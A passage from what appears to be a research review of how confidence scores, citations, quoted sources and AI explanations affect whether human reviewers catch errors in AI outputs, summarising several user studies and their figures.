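Here s is the score on the screen, and v is the probability the person assigns to the AI being right. The term b is baseline trust, which raises or lowers v regardless of the score. The term w is sensitivity to the score. If w is zero, the person ignores the score, and if it is negative, they treat a high score as a sign of error.

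After each trial the person compares the outcome, g, with what they expected. If the AI was right, g is 1, and if it was wrong, g is 0. The surprise is δ = g − v, and it changes both terms:

new b = b + α_b × δ

new w = w + α_w × δ × ln(s / (1 − s))

The learning rates α_b and α_w determine how much one surprise changes each term, and they differ depending on whether the AI was right or wrong.

On average, participants began with a b of 0.60 and a w of 0.69, so they took a score of 50% to mean a 65% chance of being right and a score of 90% to mean an 89% chance. Suppose an answer marked 90% is wrong, making δ −0.89. With the learning rates estimated for errors by the overconfident AI (0.46 for b and 0.05 for w), b falls to 0.19 and w to 0.59, and participants would take the next score of 90% to mean an 82% chance. By the end of the overconfident AI condition, b had fallen to −1.9 and w had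 risen to about 2.8. Participants then took a score of 60% to mean about a 32% chance of being right, down from 71% at the start.

The reversed score was much harder to learn. By the end, 44% of the people who saw it were still judging at most 60% of the answers correctly, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other conditions. Their estimated w was close to zero, so they had learned to ignore the score but not to treat high scores as low and low scores as high.

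Reviewers at work are unlikely to learn this fast. Each participant saw about 25 errors in 50 trials, while a reviewer whose model is wrong once in a hundred outputs would need to check about 2,500 outputs to see as many. Reviewers also seldom get the feedback this learning depends on. Participants had a strong reason to study the score because the dots gave no information, and the score was unusually informative. Someone who used it perfectly would have been right 97% of the time.

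### Less effort when the AI is confident

Reviewers who can check an output independently may check it less when its confidence score is high. In the first experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each, most of them true, and earned more for accurate answers. For each statement, they saw a link to a Google search and GPT-4o's calibrated probability that the statement was true. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when that probability was 100% than when it was 50%.

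Some of that gap may exist because statements the AI is sure about are also easier for people to judge. A second experiment gives a cleaner comparison because each participant judged some statements with the AI's probability and some without. When the probability was above 75%, seeing it made people about 7 seconds faster, from an average of about 48 seconds for all statements. They were about 4 seconds faster when it was below 25%, and only 1 second faster in between. Seeing the probability also made them use outside sources less often, by 11 percentage points when it was above 75% and by 3 points in the middle range.

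The lost effort did little harm to accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how often people would have been right using only their own evidence. This fell by 2.7 percentage points for statements the AI rated as probably false and hardly at all for the rest. The larger problem was that people overruled the AI too often. Whenever it gave a statement a probability of being true above 69% or below 33%, they would have done better to copy its answer. They trusted their own findings too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. People can therefore check less because of a high score and still reject the answer more often than they should.

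The participants were members of the public, and the statements were about things like Wikipedia facts. The evidence on specialists is more limited. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) had 28 clinicians diagnose breast ultrasound images with an AI that was right about 81% of the time. When the AI's top score was below 90%, the clinicians sensibly trusted it less, agreed with it less and took longer than when they saw no score.

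When the score was 90% or more, diagnostic accuracy was 1.5 percentage points lower than with no score. Rezaeian and colleagues attribute this drop to over-reliance, but their evidence is weak. They report a much larger drop for low scores, 8.7 points, as far from statistically significant, and the two figures are hard to reconcile. Over-reliance would be expected to raise trust and agreement, but high scores did not reliably raise either. Every clinician also saw the version without scores first, so practice, fatigue or differences between the images could have produced a change as small as 1.5 points.

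### The reviewer's own confidence

To use a confidence score well, reviewers must weigh it against their own confidence, which the score can also influence. For *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 270 people to predict from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants judged 40 profiles alone, then 40 with an AI, then another 40 alone. They always gave their own answer and their confidence in it before they saw the AI's. The AI was right on 80% of its profiles, and its average confidence was about 80%.

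While participants worked with the AI, their confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's average confidence, and it remained closer to that average after the AI was removed than it had been at the start. Their accuracy stayed at about 64% throughout. Most participants had started out less confident than the AI but more confident than their accuracy justified, so moving towards the AI's confidence made their calibration worse. Before working with the AI, more accurate participants tended to be slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17), but this correlation disappeared in the later rounds.

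People's confidence drifted less toward the AI's when they were told after each profile whether they had been right. There was no detectable difference in drift between people who received advice from the AI, shared the decision with it or watched it decide. A reviewer whose confidence has shifted toward the AI's is less able to tell which outputs they are competent to check and which they should pass to someone else.

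### When a score colours the whole judgement

A percentage can also change how people rate qualities it does not measure. In *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing*, Du, Liu and Xian (2026) gave 214 university teachers in China-related language settings the same Chinese-language course paper with a report from a fictional AI detector. The "AI content" shown in the report was either 7% or 87%. Half of the teachers also saw four ordinary sentences of the paper in red, and their report included a request for manual review of such passages. The table shows the average grade out of 100.

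| "AI content" in the report | No red sentences | Four red sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 73.3 | 71.9 |
| 87% | 60.6 | 51.6 |

The red sentences made no reliable difference to the grade when the percentage was low, but lowered the grade by another 9 points when the percentage was high. Some of the drop may be a deliberate penalty for suspected cheating. Such a penalty does not easily explain why teachers also rated the paper's logical structure lower (3.5 out of 7, compared with 4.5 without the red sentences), since the quality of an argument does not depend on who wrote it. Teachers seem to have judged the whole paper more harshly once they suspected a machine had written it.

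Du and colleagues used a single paper and two extreme percentages, and only 16 of the teachers had ever used a detection tool. No teacher graded the paper without a report, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gap came from the high figure lowering grades rather than the low figure raising them. It does show how much one number can change an expert's judgement of the same text. A high confidence score might similarly make a model's weak reasoning look sounder than it is, though this experiment did not test that.

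### Doubt in words

Chatbots more often express doubt in words, such as "I'm not sure, but...". A 2024 paper by Kim, Liao and colleagues, which takes its title from that phrase, examines how such wording affects reliance and trust. Words feel natural in conversation, but people give very different weight to phrases that sound alike. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how the phrase introducing an answer affected how often people would rely on it.

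| Introductory phrase | Share of the time people relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm not 100% sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be noise, since every figure is a multiple of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase. People relied on "I'm not 100% sure" as rarely as on a plain "I'm not sure", even though the first is literally true of an answer with a 99% chance of being right. The "maybe" that follows it may be why. A model that hedges like this on every answer would lead reviewers to reject good answers along with bad ones.

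Hedges help reviewers catch errors only if the model hedges more often when it is wrong than when it is right, which these figures don't measure. Developers can check a numerical confidence score directly against actual accuracy, but to check a phrase, they first have to decide what percentage it stands for. Numbers are also easier to compare across a long list of outputs. However, "87%" looks like a measurement even when the model has only generated a plausible figure.

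### The case for and against showing a score

In the second fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, people classified 72.3% of the statements correctly when they saw the AI's probability and 68.9% when they did not. This is good evidence that seeing the probability helped, but it does not isolate the benefit of showing confidence, because people could also see from the probability which answer the AI favoured. A plain "true" or "false" might have provided much of the same benefit.

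In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 100 students ten visual puzzles each, asking them to find the missing panel in a pattern. Some students worked alone. The others saw an AI's answer, either by itself or with one addition: the probability of each option, a heat map of the parts of the image that had influenced the answer, or a written explanation. The researchers chose puzzles so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four.

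Students who saw probabilities recovered from 37.5% of the AI's errors, meaning that they rejected the wrong answer and found the right one. Those who saw written explanations recovered from 16.2%. Each group had 20 students who faced four errors each, so these rates amount to 30 and 13 recoveries. The differences among the four AI displays narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). Accuracy was 24.6% without the AI and between 53.5% and 60.5% with it, and did not differ reliably among the displays. The probabilities came from a different AI model than the explanations, so the format may not explain the difference in recovery.

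In a second experiment, with 80 students and logic questions from a law school admission test, the order reversed. Students recovered from 35.0% of the model's errors when shown probabilities and 47.5% when shown its explanations. Their overall accuracy with probabilities was 47.0%, no better than the 48.5% of students who saw only the answer, and well below the 60% they would have scored by copying the AI every time. Cohen and colleagues note that the model often gave very high probabilities to its wrong answers. Such scores don't help reviewers catch those errors and may lead them to accept the wrong answers.

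Earlier studies are just as divided. According to Nizri and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues found in 2020 that scores helped people adjust their trust to the model's reliability in each case, but that this was not enough to improve their decisions. Vodrahalli and colleagues reported in 2022 that people made better decisions when a model overstated its confidence. That can happen when people overrule a good model too often, as they did in the fact-checking experiment. Overstated confidence would be dangerous when reviewers have to catch the model's remaining mistakes.

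On balance, a score is worth showing when it separates right outputs from wrong ones on the given task and reviewers have a way to check the doubtful ones. The score need not be precise. Agarwal and colleagues also tried reducing the AI's probability to three values, 24%, 57% and 81%, and people were right 72.5% of the time, as accurate as they were with the full range. Three levels would also avoid implying that the difference between 87% and 91% is meaningful. Other designs mark the uncertain words within an output, or use the score to decide which outputs people review.

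Someone has to keep checking high-scoring outputs, however the scores are presented, because reviewers who trust the scores will rarely notice if they become inaccurate. If a model gives 9,000 outputs a confidence score of 99%, a random sample of 300 should contain about three errors. Finding fifteen would suggest that the true accuracy is nearer 95%, and that the 9,000 outputs contain about 450 errors instead of 90.

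## Citations and links to sources

A reviewer can use a confidence score to decide which claims to check, but still needs something to check them against. Citations provide this, and many chatbots now attach them to their answers. Citations should help reviewers catch more errors by saving them the work of searching for a source. But reviewers who see a citation can also assume, without clicking on it, that somebody has already checked the claim, and this should lead them to catch fewer errors. Which effect is larger depends on how many reviewers open the source and how much work is left once they have.

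### What it takes to verify a cited claim

To check a claim against its source, a reviewer has to open the link, find the relevant passage, compare it with the claim, and look for anything important that the model left out. At each step, the reviewer can catch some kinds of errors but not others.

| What the reviewer does | Errors this can expose | Errors that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Sees that there is a citation | A claim with no source | All others |
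| Opens the source | An invented or plainly irrelevant source | A real source on the right subject that does not support the claim |
| Finds the passage | A claim that appears nowhere in the source | A passage that gives a different figure or conclusion |
| Compares it with the claim | A wrong figure or a reversed finding | A missing qualification |
| Reads the rest of the source | An omission | A mistake in the source itself |

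People usually check an answer by looking up its claims in the source, so they will miss a caveat that appears only in the source. Even a reviewer who checks every claim can be misled. *Learning to Generate Answers with Citations via Factual Consistency Models* (2024) warns that a correctly cited passage may be false, or misleading without more context about where it came from.

### Citations that nobody opens

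Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Each group saw answers with either zero, one or five citations. Some people saw relevant citations, the top Google results for the text of the answer, while others saw web addresses picked at random from the results for other participants' questions.

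Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could easily be due to chance. After adjustment for differences among the participants, relevant citations added 0.39 points and random ones about 0.13. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increase trust, but the 0.13-point increase could be due to chance. They also analysed the 3,040 ratings as if each were independent, although only 303 people gave them, which makes every difference look more certain than it is.

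*Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) supports their conclusion with better evidence, from a large randomised experiment with a representative sample of the US population. Links and citations made people trust AI search results more, even when the links were wrong or the model had made them up.

Studies of which answers people prefer have more mixed results. In *Search Arena* (2025), a study of models that search the web, citations that supported a claim and citations that were irrelevant to it raised an answer's appeal almost equally (coefficients of 0.29 and 0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Users of *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, did prefer citations that were relevant and correctly attributed. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people liked a wider range of sources but fewer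 citations overall, and that they marked answers down when the citations in the text did not match the reference list. Readers can spot this mismatch without opening the sources, so the finding is weak evidence of whether they would notice that a real source does not support the claim.

### How often people look

In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, participants checked citations on 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or about 10%. Just moving the mouse over a citation number to see the web address counted as a check, so participants must have read sources for even fewer answers. Of the 101 people shown answers with five citations, 59 checked at least once, compared with 24 of the 96 people shown answers with one.

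People reported less trust in the answers they checked. They may have checked because they were already doubtful, or become doubtful because of what they saw, but the data don't show which. Answers with random citations that people had checked scored 7.55 for trust, no better than answers with no citation. Yet people who discovered a random citation trusted later answers as much as before. They seem to have treated it as a fault in that answer alone.

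Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) recorded whether people clicked on links to sources in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people eight difficult questions each, with answers from an AI called Theta, and four of the eight answers included links. People opened at least one link in 318 of 1,232 cases, or 26%. They differed sharply in how often they did so, with 189 people never opening a link and 45 opening at least one every time.

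An expression of doubt may prompt people to check the source. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* (Sohn, Hong and Park, 2025) reports a pilot in which six people opened the source for 30% of ordinary answers and 70% of answers that began with "I'm not sure". After opening it, they accepted 58% of answers whose source was relevant and 16% of those whose source was irrelevant. The researchers had made half of the answers correct regardless of whether the source was relevant, so many of the answers people rejected over a bad citation were probably correct.

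The pilot's figures also imply that when participants had not opened the source, they accepted nearly every answer with an irrelevant source but only about 62% of answers with a relevant one. This is odd, because they had no way of knowing which sources were relevant. With six participants, the difference may be noise, but it is a reason not to rely on the other figures either.

### Sources, explanations and wrong answers

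Kim and colleagues also tested whether links help people catch errors. Theta gave the wrong answer to half of the questions, and its answers came alone, with an explanation, with links, or with both. The explanations were a few sentences of supporting detail, not accounts of how the model reached its answer. The links mostly led to accurate and relevant pages. If we count an answer that differs from Theta's as a flag, the published averages give these rates.

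| Shown with Theta's answer | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity (d′) | Threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22% | 33% | −0.33 | 0.61 |
| Explanation | 17% | 22% | −0.17 | 0.86 |
| Links | 32% | 27% | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Explanation and links | 23% | 20% | 0.10 | 0.79 |

A negative d′ means people rejected right answers more often than wrong ones. This happened because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people got wrong in a trial run, so Theta's wrong answers tended to sound more plausible than its right ones. The absolute figures are therefore a poor guide to ordinary use, but the differences between the rows are informative.

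Explanations mainly raised people's threshold for flagging an error, so they accepted more outputs, both correct and incorrect. Links made people better at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones and barely changed the threshold. Adding an explanation to the links reduced the catch rate from 32% to 23%, which erased most of the gain from the links. People opened links slightly less often when there was also an explanation, though that difference could be due to chance.

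When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, links also raised people's confidence in their final answers from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, even though about two thirds of those answers were wrong. Twenty-nine participants said they had rejected some answers because those answers had no links. Doing this would help only if a model left out links more often when it was wrong.

People who opened a link caught 37% of the wrong answers, compared with 24% for people who had links but didn't open them. Their false-alarm rate was also lower, at 18% against 25%. They chose to click and spent about twice as long on the question, so they may have been more careful people to begin with. They still accepted 63% of the wrong answers after opening a page that probably contained the right one. They may have failed to find the relevant passage, or skimmed it and seen what they expected.

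Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, so people could have caught those errors without following a link. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but gave the populations as 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People caught 30% of the wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations and 17% of those with consistent ones. Since the contradictions arose by accident in only three questions, those questions may also have been easier. Even so, most people missed or excused the contradictions.

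### Quoted passages instead of whole documents

If people give up when they have to find the source passage, software can find it for them. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested this with 162 members of the public, who checked details that an AI had extracted from three news articles about endangered animals. Each article had five fields, such as the study's location and main finding. About 30% of the entries were errors that the researchers had created by asking the same model for plausible mistakes.

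One group could open the full article. A second saw the three paragraphs that shared the most relevant words with the field and the AI's entry. A third saw an explanation generated by a language model. The researchers had prompted the model to justify the entry, but when the entry was wrong, the explanation sometimes gave reasons against it. The times below are for correct judgements only, and the rates are calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance figures.

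| What people saw | Time per entry | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity (d′) | Threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 74% | 9% | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 81% | 16% | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 41% | 2% | 1.8 | 1.2 |

Overall accuracy did not differ reliably among the groups, ranging from 81% to 86%. People who read the explanations were the fastest, but they missed more than half of the errors, which the overall accuracy figure does not show. They could tell correct entries from errors about as well as the other groups, as far as pooled averages can show, but they were far more willing to accept an entry. They also reported more trust in the AI that had extracted the data (5.4 out of 7, against 4.1 with the full article), although they did not rate the explanations themselves as more trustworthy than the articles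 or paragraphs.

The paragraphs saved 13 seconds per entry without reducing the catch rate, which is good evidence for quoting the source beside the claim. However, people also rejected more correct entries, perhaps because they were unwilling to approve an entry that the paragraphs did not fully confirm. At the same rates, reviewers checking 1,000 entries, 50 of them wrong, would catch 37 errors and reject 87 correct entries with the full article. With the paragraphs, they would catch 40 errors and reject 151 correct entries. Handling the extra rejections could use up much of the time saved.

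The effect of the display also depended on the type of entry. For a place name or a single technology, the three displays gave similar accuracy. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were reliably more accurate than people with explanations. They were also somewhat more accurate than people with paragraphs, though this second difference could be chance. Three paragraphs may not contain everything a summary should cover. They can also mislead, because the software chose them by searching for words from the AI's own entry. When that entry was wrong, the software favoured the parts of the article that most resembled it.

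Irons and colleagues excluded from all of these figures any article for which a participant had not opened the supporting material or, in the groups with paragraphs or explanations, had opened it for fewer than four of the five entries. The comparison is therefore a good test of how evidence affects people who read it, but not of whether people will read it.

### Matching claim to claim

A reviewer given a quoted passage must still work out which part of it relates to which part of the answer. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built an interface that does this matching for research papers. A language model first splits each paper into single claims and finds the sentences that support them. When a user asks a question, the model also splits the answer into claims and pairs them with claims from the papers. Teal cards show the matched claims, red cards show relevant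 claims that the answer left out, and a bar shows the share covered. The interface also flags parts of the answer that seem to lack support. Unlike an ordinary citation, the red cards let a reviewer check from the source to the answer, which reveals omissions.

Twenty-six researchers and engineers at NASA used PaperTrail for one task and an ordinary interface for another. In the ordinary interface, users could click a sentence to see the original text behind it. In each task, they had about 20 minutes to improve a 300-word draft that a language model had written about four papers on Mars exploration, and they could ask the model about the papers.

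Participants trusted the model less with PaperTrail, rating their trust at 3.68 out of 7 compared with 4.22 without it, although the model was the same. They rewrote about a quarter of the draft's wording either way. On a scale where 1 means an untouched draft, the finished texts averaged 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it. Participants' confidence in the result was also similar.

Lower trust did not lead to more editing, but it is unclear whether people caught more errors, because Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured how many words changed, not whether the changes were corrections. A single changed figure can matter more than a rewritten paragraph. PaperTrail also marked claims in the model's chat answers but not in the separate draft that people had to correct, so they had to apply any doubts about those claims to the draft themselves.

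Participants blamed a lack of time. Answers took about 90 seconds to appear, and one participant wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint." They also rated PaperTrail as less usable than the ordinary interface, and one called it cluttered on a small laptop screen. Fine-grained evidence gives people more to read, so it saves effort only if it spares them a longer search elsewhere.

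### Tying a number to its table cell

When the source is a table, software can link a claim to a single value. *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for doing this called SymGen. The model writes the name of a cell, such as the one for the visiting team's city or a player's points, and a separate program fills in the cell's value. The model therefore cannot miscopy a value it has linked, although it can link to the wrong cell. When the reader points at the value, the interface names the cell and highlights it in the table.

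Links to the wrong cell are rare but hard to notice. In a sample of basketball reports written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, more than 99% of the links went to the right cell. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues give an example of a wrong link in the instructions for their experiment. A report says Stephen Curry scored 38 points when he scored 37. The 38 links to a real number in the table, but that number is his team's three-point percentage. A reviewer who checks only that the numbers match, without reading the cell's label, will miss the error.

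The experiment used this kind of error. Sixty people each checked four reports, two with links and two without, and each report had a 50% chance of containing one wrong cell whose value was within two of the correct one. Links cut the average time by about 20%, from 2.50 to 1.98 minutes, which is useful because a reviewer can check more reports in an hour. However, people found errors no more often with links, even though they were slightly more confident in their answers (4.63 out of 5, compared with 4.44 without links).

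SymGen also doesn't link the words around the numbers to a source. A sentence might give both teams' scores correctly but describe the loser's performance as dominant. All of its links would be correct, and a reviewer would have no link to check for "dominant".

### One wrong figure in three displays

One article that Irons and colleagues used reports a Scottish study of the capercaillie, a threatened bird. Putting out carrion for predators reduced the share of nests they raided from 53% to 22%, and the number of chicks per hen rose by 130%. Suppose a model links to the right article but writes that carrion "cut nest predation from 53% to 32% and raised chick numbers per hen by 130%".

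With a bare link, reviewers who don't click won't see that the source contradicts the claim, and in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, links went unclicked in about three quarters of cases. Reviewers who do click may also miss the error. If they see that the article is about capercaillie and carrion and stop there, they will be reassured without having checked the claim.

When the passage is quoted under the sentence, a reviewer can compare 22% with 32% in a few seconds. This works only if the software picks the right passage. A paragraph that describes the feeding but not the results would look just as relevant, but it wouldn't contradict the sentence.

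A claim-by-claim table separates the wrong figure from the right ones around it:

| Claim in the sentence | What the article reports |
|---|---|
| Carrion reduced nest predation | It did |
| Predation was 53% before | 53% |
| Predation fell to 32% | 22% |
| Chicks per hen rose by 130% | 130% |
| Not mentioned | The study took place in Scotland |

The last row is an omission, probably a harmless one. A long list of such rows could hide the one omission that matters, so the software would need to rank them.

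The table should also show the article's own figures, not just a tick for "supported". PaperTrail flags evidence when its semantic similarity score falls below a threshold, and two sentences that differ by one digit are likely to score as nearly identical. If the model had filled in the figure from a data table, as in SymGen, it could not have turned 22% into 32%. But it could still have referred to the wrong cell. The two columns would then match, so the reviewer would also need to see the cell's label.

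## Verdicts and explanations compared with evidence alone

A reviewer with the right passage on the screen still has to decide whether it supports the claim. A model can make that decision for them by giving a verdict, such as "inaccurate", and an explanation to support it. An evidence-only display shows search results and quoted sources without the AI's reasoning or verdict. Which display works better depends on whether reviewers use the explanation to test the answer or let it persuade them.

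### The case for and against explanations

A model's explanation can reveal that its verdict is wrong. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. The model rejected the true claim that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and is buried in New York, but its explanation placed his death in Osterville, Massachusetts, and his grave in the Bronx. Readers could notice that contradiction, but the verdict "false" alone would have given them no sign of the error.

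However, a model can defend a wrong answer just as fluently. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to argue for a false claim about the baseball manager Joe Torre, it wrote that he ranked third in history with 2,326 wins. The number of wins was right, but he ranked fifth. Readers who didn't know his rank had no reason to doubt the sentence.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. Suppose an AI reports that a maze has a way out and draws the path. Tracing the path takes much less effort than solving the maze. Most explanations do not make the answer easier to check in this way. An AI that classifies a film review as positive might highlight the praise for the special effects, but the review may still end by calling the film terrible, so the reader has to read all of it.

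Some explanations can show that an answer is right but not that it is wrong. If the path drawn through a maze crosses a wall, the explanation is wrong, but the maze may still have another way out. A reviewer who rejects an answer because of a bad explanation can therefore reject a correct answer. A path to one exit also doesn't show which of three exits is nearest. Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest path to each exit.

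Fok and Weld compared this theory with results from 29 tasks in earlier studies. In the five tasks where they judged that the explanations allowed verification, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three, people who saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores also did better than either alone. This pattern fits the theory well, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, and what counts as allowing verification is partly a matter of judgement.

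On this view, an explanation does not need to describe how the model reached its answer. A checkable proof is useful even if the model wrote it after guessing the answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, gives more weight to faithfulness, meaning that an explanation reflects the model's actual decision process, because an unfaithful explanation can hide the ways a model fails. Both positions are reasonable, since faithfulness matters most to someone predicting the model's next mistake, while a reviewer deciding whether to approve one answer mainly needs something to check.

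### When checking is worth the effort

People may not use an explanation even when it would let them check the answer. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) treats over-reliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 5% of answers are wrong and each missed error wastes 40 minutes later. A perfect check then saves an average of two minutes per answer. If the only way to check is to redo a ten-minute task, the reviewer is better off accepting every answer. An explanation that takes five minutes to follow is still too slow, but one that takes a minute makes checking worthwhile. If the model improves until only 1% of its answers are wrong, the average saving drops to 24 seconds, and even the one-minute check takes more time than it saves.

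Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five studies with 731 people, who solved mazes with a simulated AI. On easy mazes, people followed wrong answers equally often with and without explanations. On harder mazes, explanations reduced over-reliance, and easier-to-follow explanations reduced it more. Higher pay for correct answers also reduced over-reliance. Mazes suit the theory unusually well, however, because a drawn path can show whether the answer is correct.

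The experiments by Cohen and colleagues show how much the task can matter. On their law school admission questions, explanations raised people's accuracy from 48.5% with the AI's answer alone to 72.5%, higher than the AI's own 60%. The explanations helped people correct wrong answers and also made them more likely to accept right ones. Explanations by human experts raised accuracy only to 55.5%.

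Explanations did not help on the visual puzzles, and a smaller experiment suggests that they only made people more confident. In that experiment, 27 people answered each puzzle first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and finally after seeing a written explanation or a heat map. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the answer, then slipped to 48.8% when they saw the explanation. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 when they saw the explanation.

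The results may differ because readers can check an argument about a short text line by line, but have to translate a description of shapes back into the picture. Different models wrote the explanations for the two tasks, so the quality of the explanations may also have mattered. Fok and Weld had listed an earlier experiment on logical reasoning among those whose explanations did not allow verification. The law school result suggests that whether an explanation allows verification depends on how well it is written as well as on the task.

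### How explanations hide a model's errors

Si and colleagues compared explanations with evidence in an experiment on 80 crowdworkers. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them true, from a collection people had written to fool others. GPT-3.5 judged the same claims using ten paragraphs from Wikipedia and was right about 78% of them. Each of five groups of 16 people saw a different display. In the last two columns below, any disagreement with the AI's verdict counts as a flag, even in the groups that never saw the verdict.

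| What people saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Sensitivity (d′) | Threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% | 0.91 | 0.35 |
| Explanation with verdict | 87% | 35% | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% | 0.76 | 0.23 |

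When the AI was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who saw only the claim, which is over-reliance in the strict sense. This effect isn't visible in overall accuracy, which was 74% with explanations and 73% with paragraphs of evidence. Checking a claim took one minute with an explanation and two and a half minutes with the paragraphs.

As the AI improves, average accuracy becomes a worse guide to whether people catch its errors. Compared with the paragraphs, explanations raised accuracy by 8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 19 when the AI was wrong, so average accuracy is the same for both when the AI is right about 70% of the time. If the AI were right 99% of the time and people behaved the same way, average accuracy would be about 86% with explanations and 79% with paragraphs. Someone choosing by average accuracy would pick the explanations, although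 people missed 65% of the AI's errors with them and 46% with the paragraphs.

People given both the explanation and the paragraphs did not reliably do better than people given the paragraphs alone, and they were no faster. When people with only an explanation overruled a wrong verdict, their most common reason was that the explanation contradicted itself. Such contradictions also seem to have helped people in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. A reviewer who depends on them will miss any error whose explanation is consistent.

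### Arguments for and against an answer

A contrastive explanation argues both for and against an answer. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, it raised people's accuracy from 35% to 56% when the AI was wrong but lowered it from 87% to 73% when the AI was right. It seems to have made people less inclined to accept the AI's answers without making them much better at telling which ones were wrong.

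People usually chose whichever side seemed more convincing. In about a quarter of cases, both sides supported the same answer, sometimes because GPT-3.5 had failed to produce an argument for the wrong one. A model that was better at producing arguments for wrong answers would give readers this clue less often.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested two-sided explanations on problems that people could hardly check themselves. High school graduates judged a model's answers to science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each display was shown to 25 participants, who each saw four right and four wrong answers. Some saw the model's reasoning trace, which is the working it writes before answering. Others saw a summary of the trace or an explanation that another model wrote afterwards.

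| Shown with the answer | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity (d′) | Threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 40% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Explanation for the answer | 42% | 26% | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Explanation for and against | 53% | 32% | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 49% | 34% | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Full reasoning trace | 46% | 25% | 0.57 | 0.39 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanation improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The figures don't support this, because the full trace gave the same overall accuracy, 60.4%, and about the same sensitivity. The two-sided explanation differed in that it didn't make people more inclined to accept answers. Its higher catch rate is uncertain, because each group judged only about 100 wrong answers and chance could easily produce a 7-point difference.

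People's opinions were a poor guide to which display helped. They most often rated the one-sided explanation helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although another model had written it after the answer was produced. When they found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time but judged it correctly only 56% of the time.

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) proposes testing whether people can find the step where the reasoning went wrong. This would distinguish reviewers who understood the error from those who rejected the answer because its explanation read badly.

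### Sending doubtful sentences to people

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, made a much larger comparison of verdicts and explanations with evidence alone. It used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label served as the correct answer.

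The AI checker, a specially trained version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of usable runs that agreed with it as the confidence score.

The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Crowdworkers who researched the sentences without its help were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. They did better than the AI only where it was unsure. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence score was 62% or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the crowdworkers' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Using the majority vote for those sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

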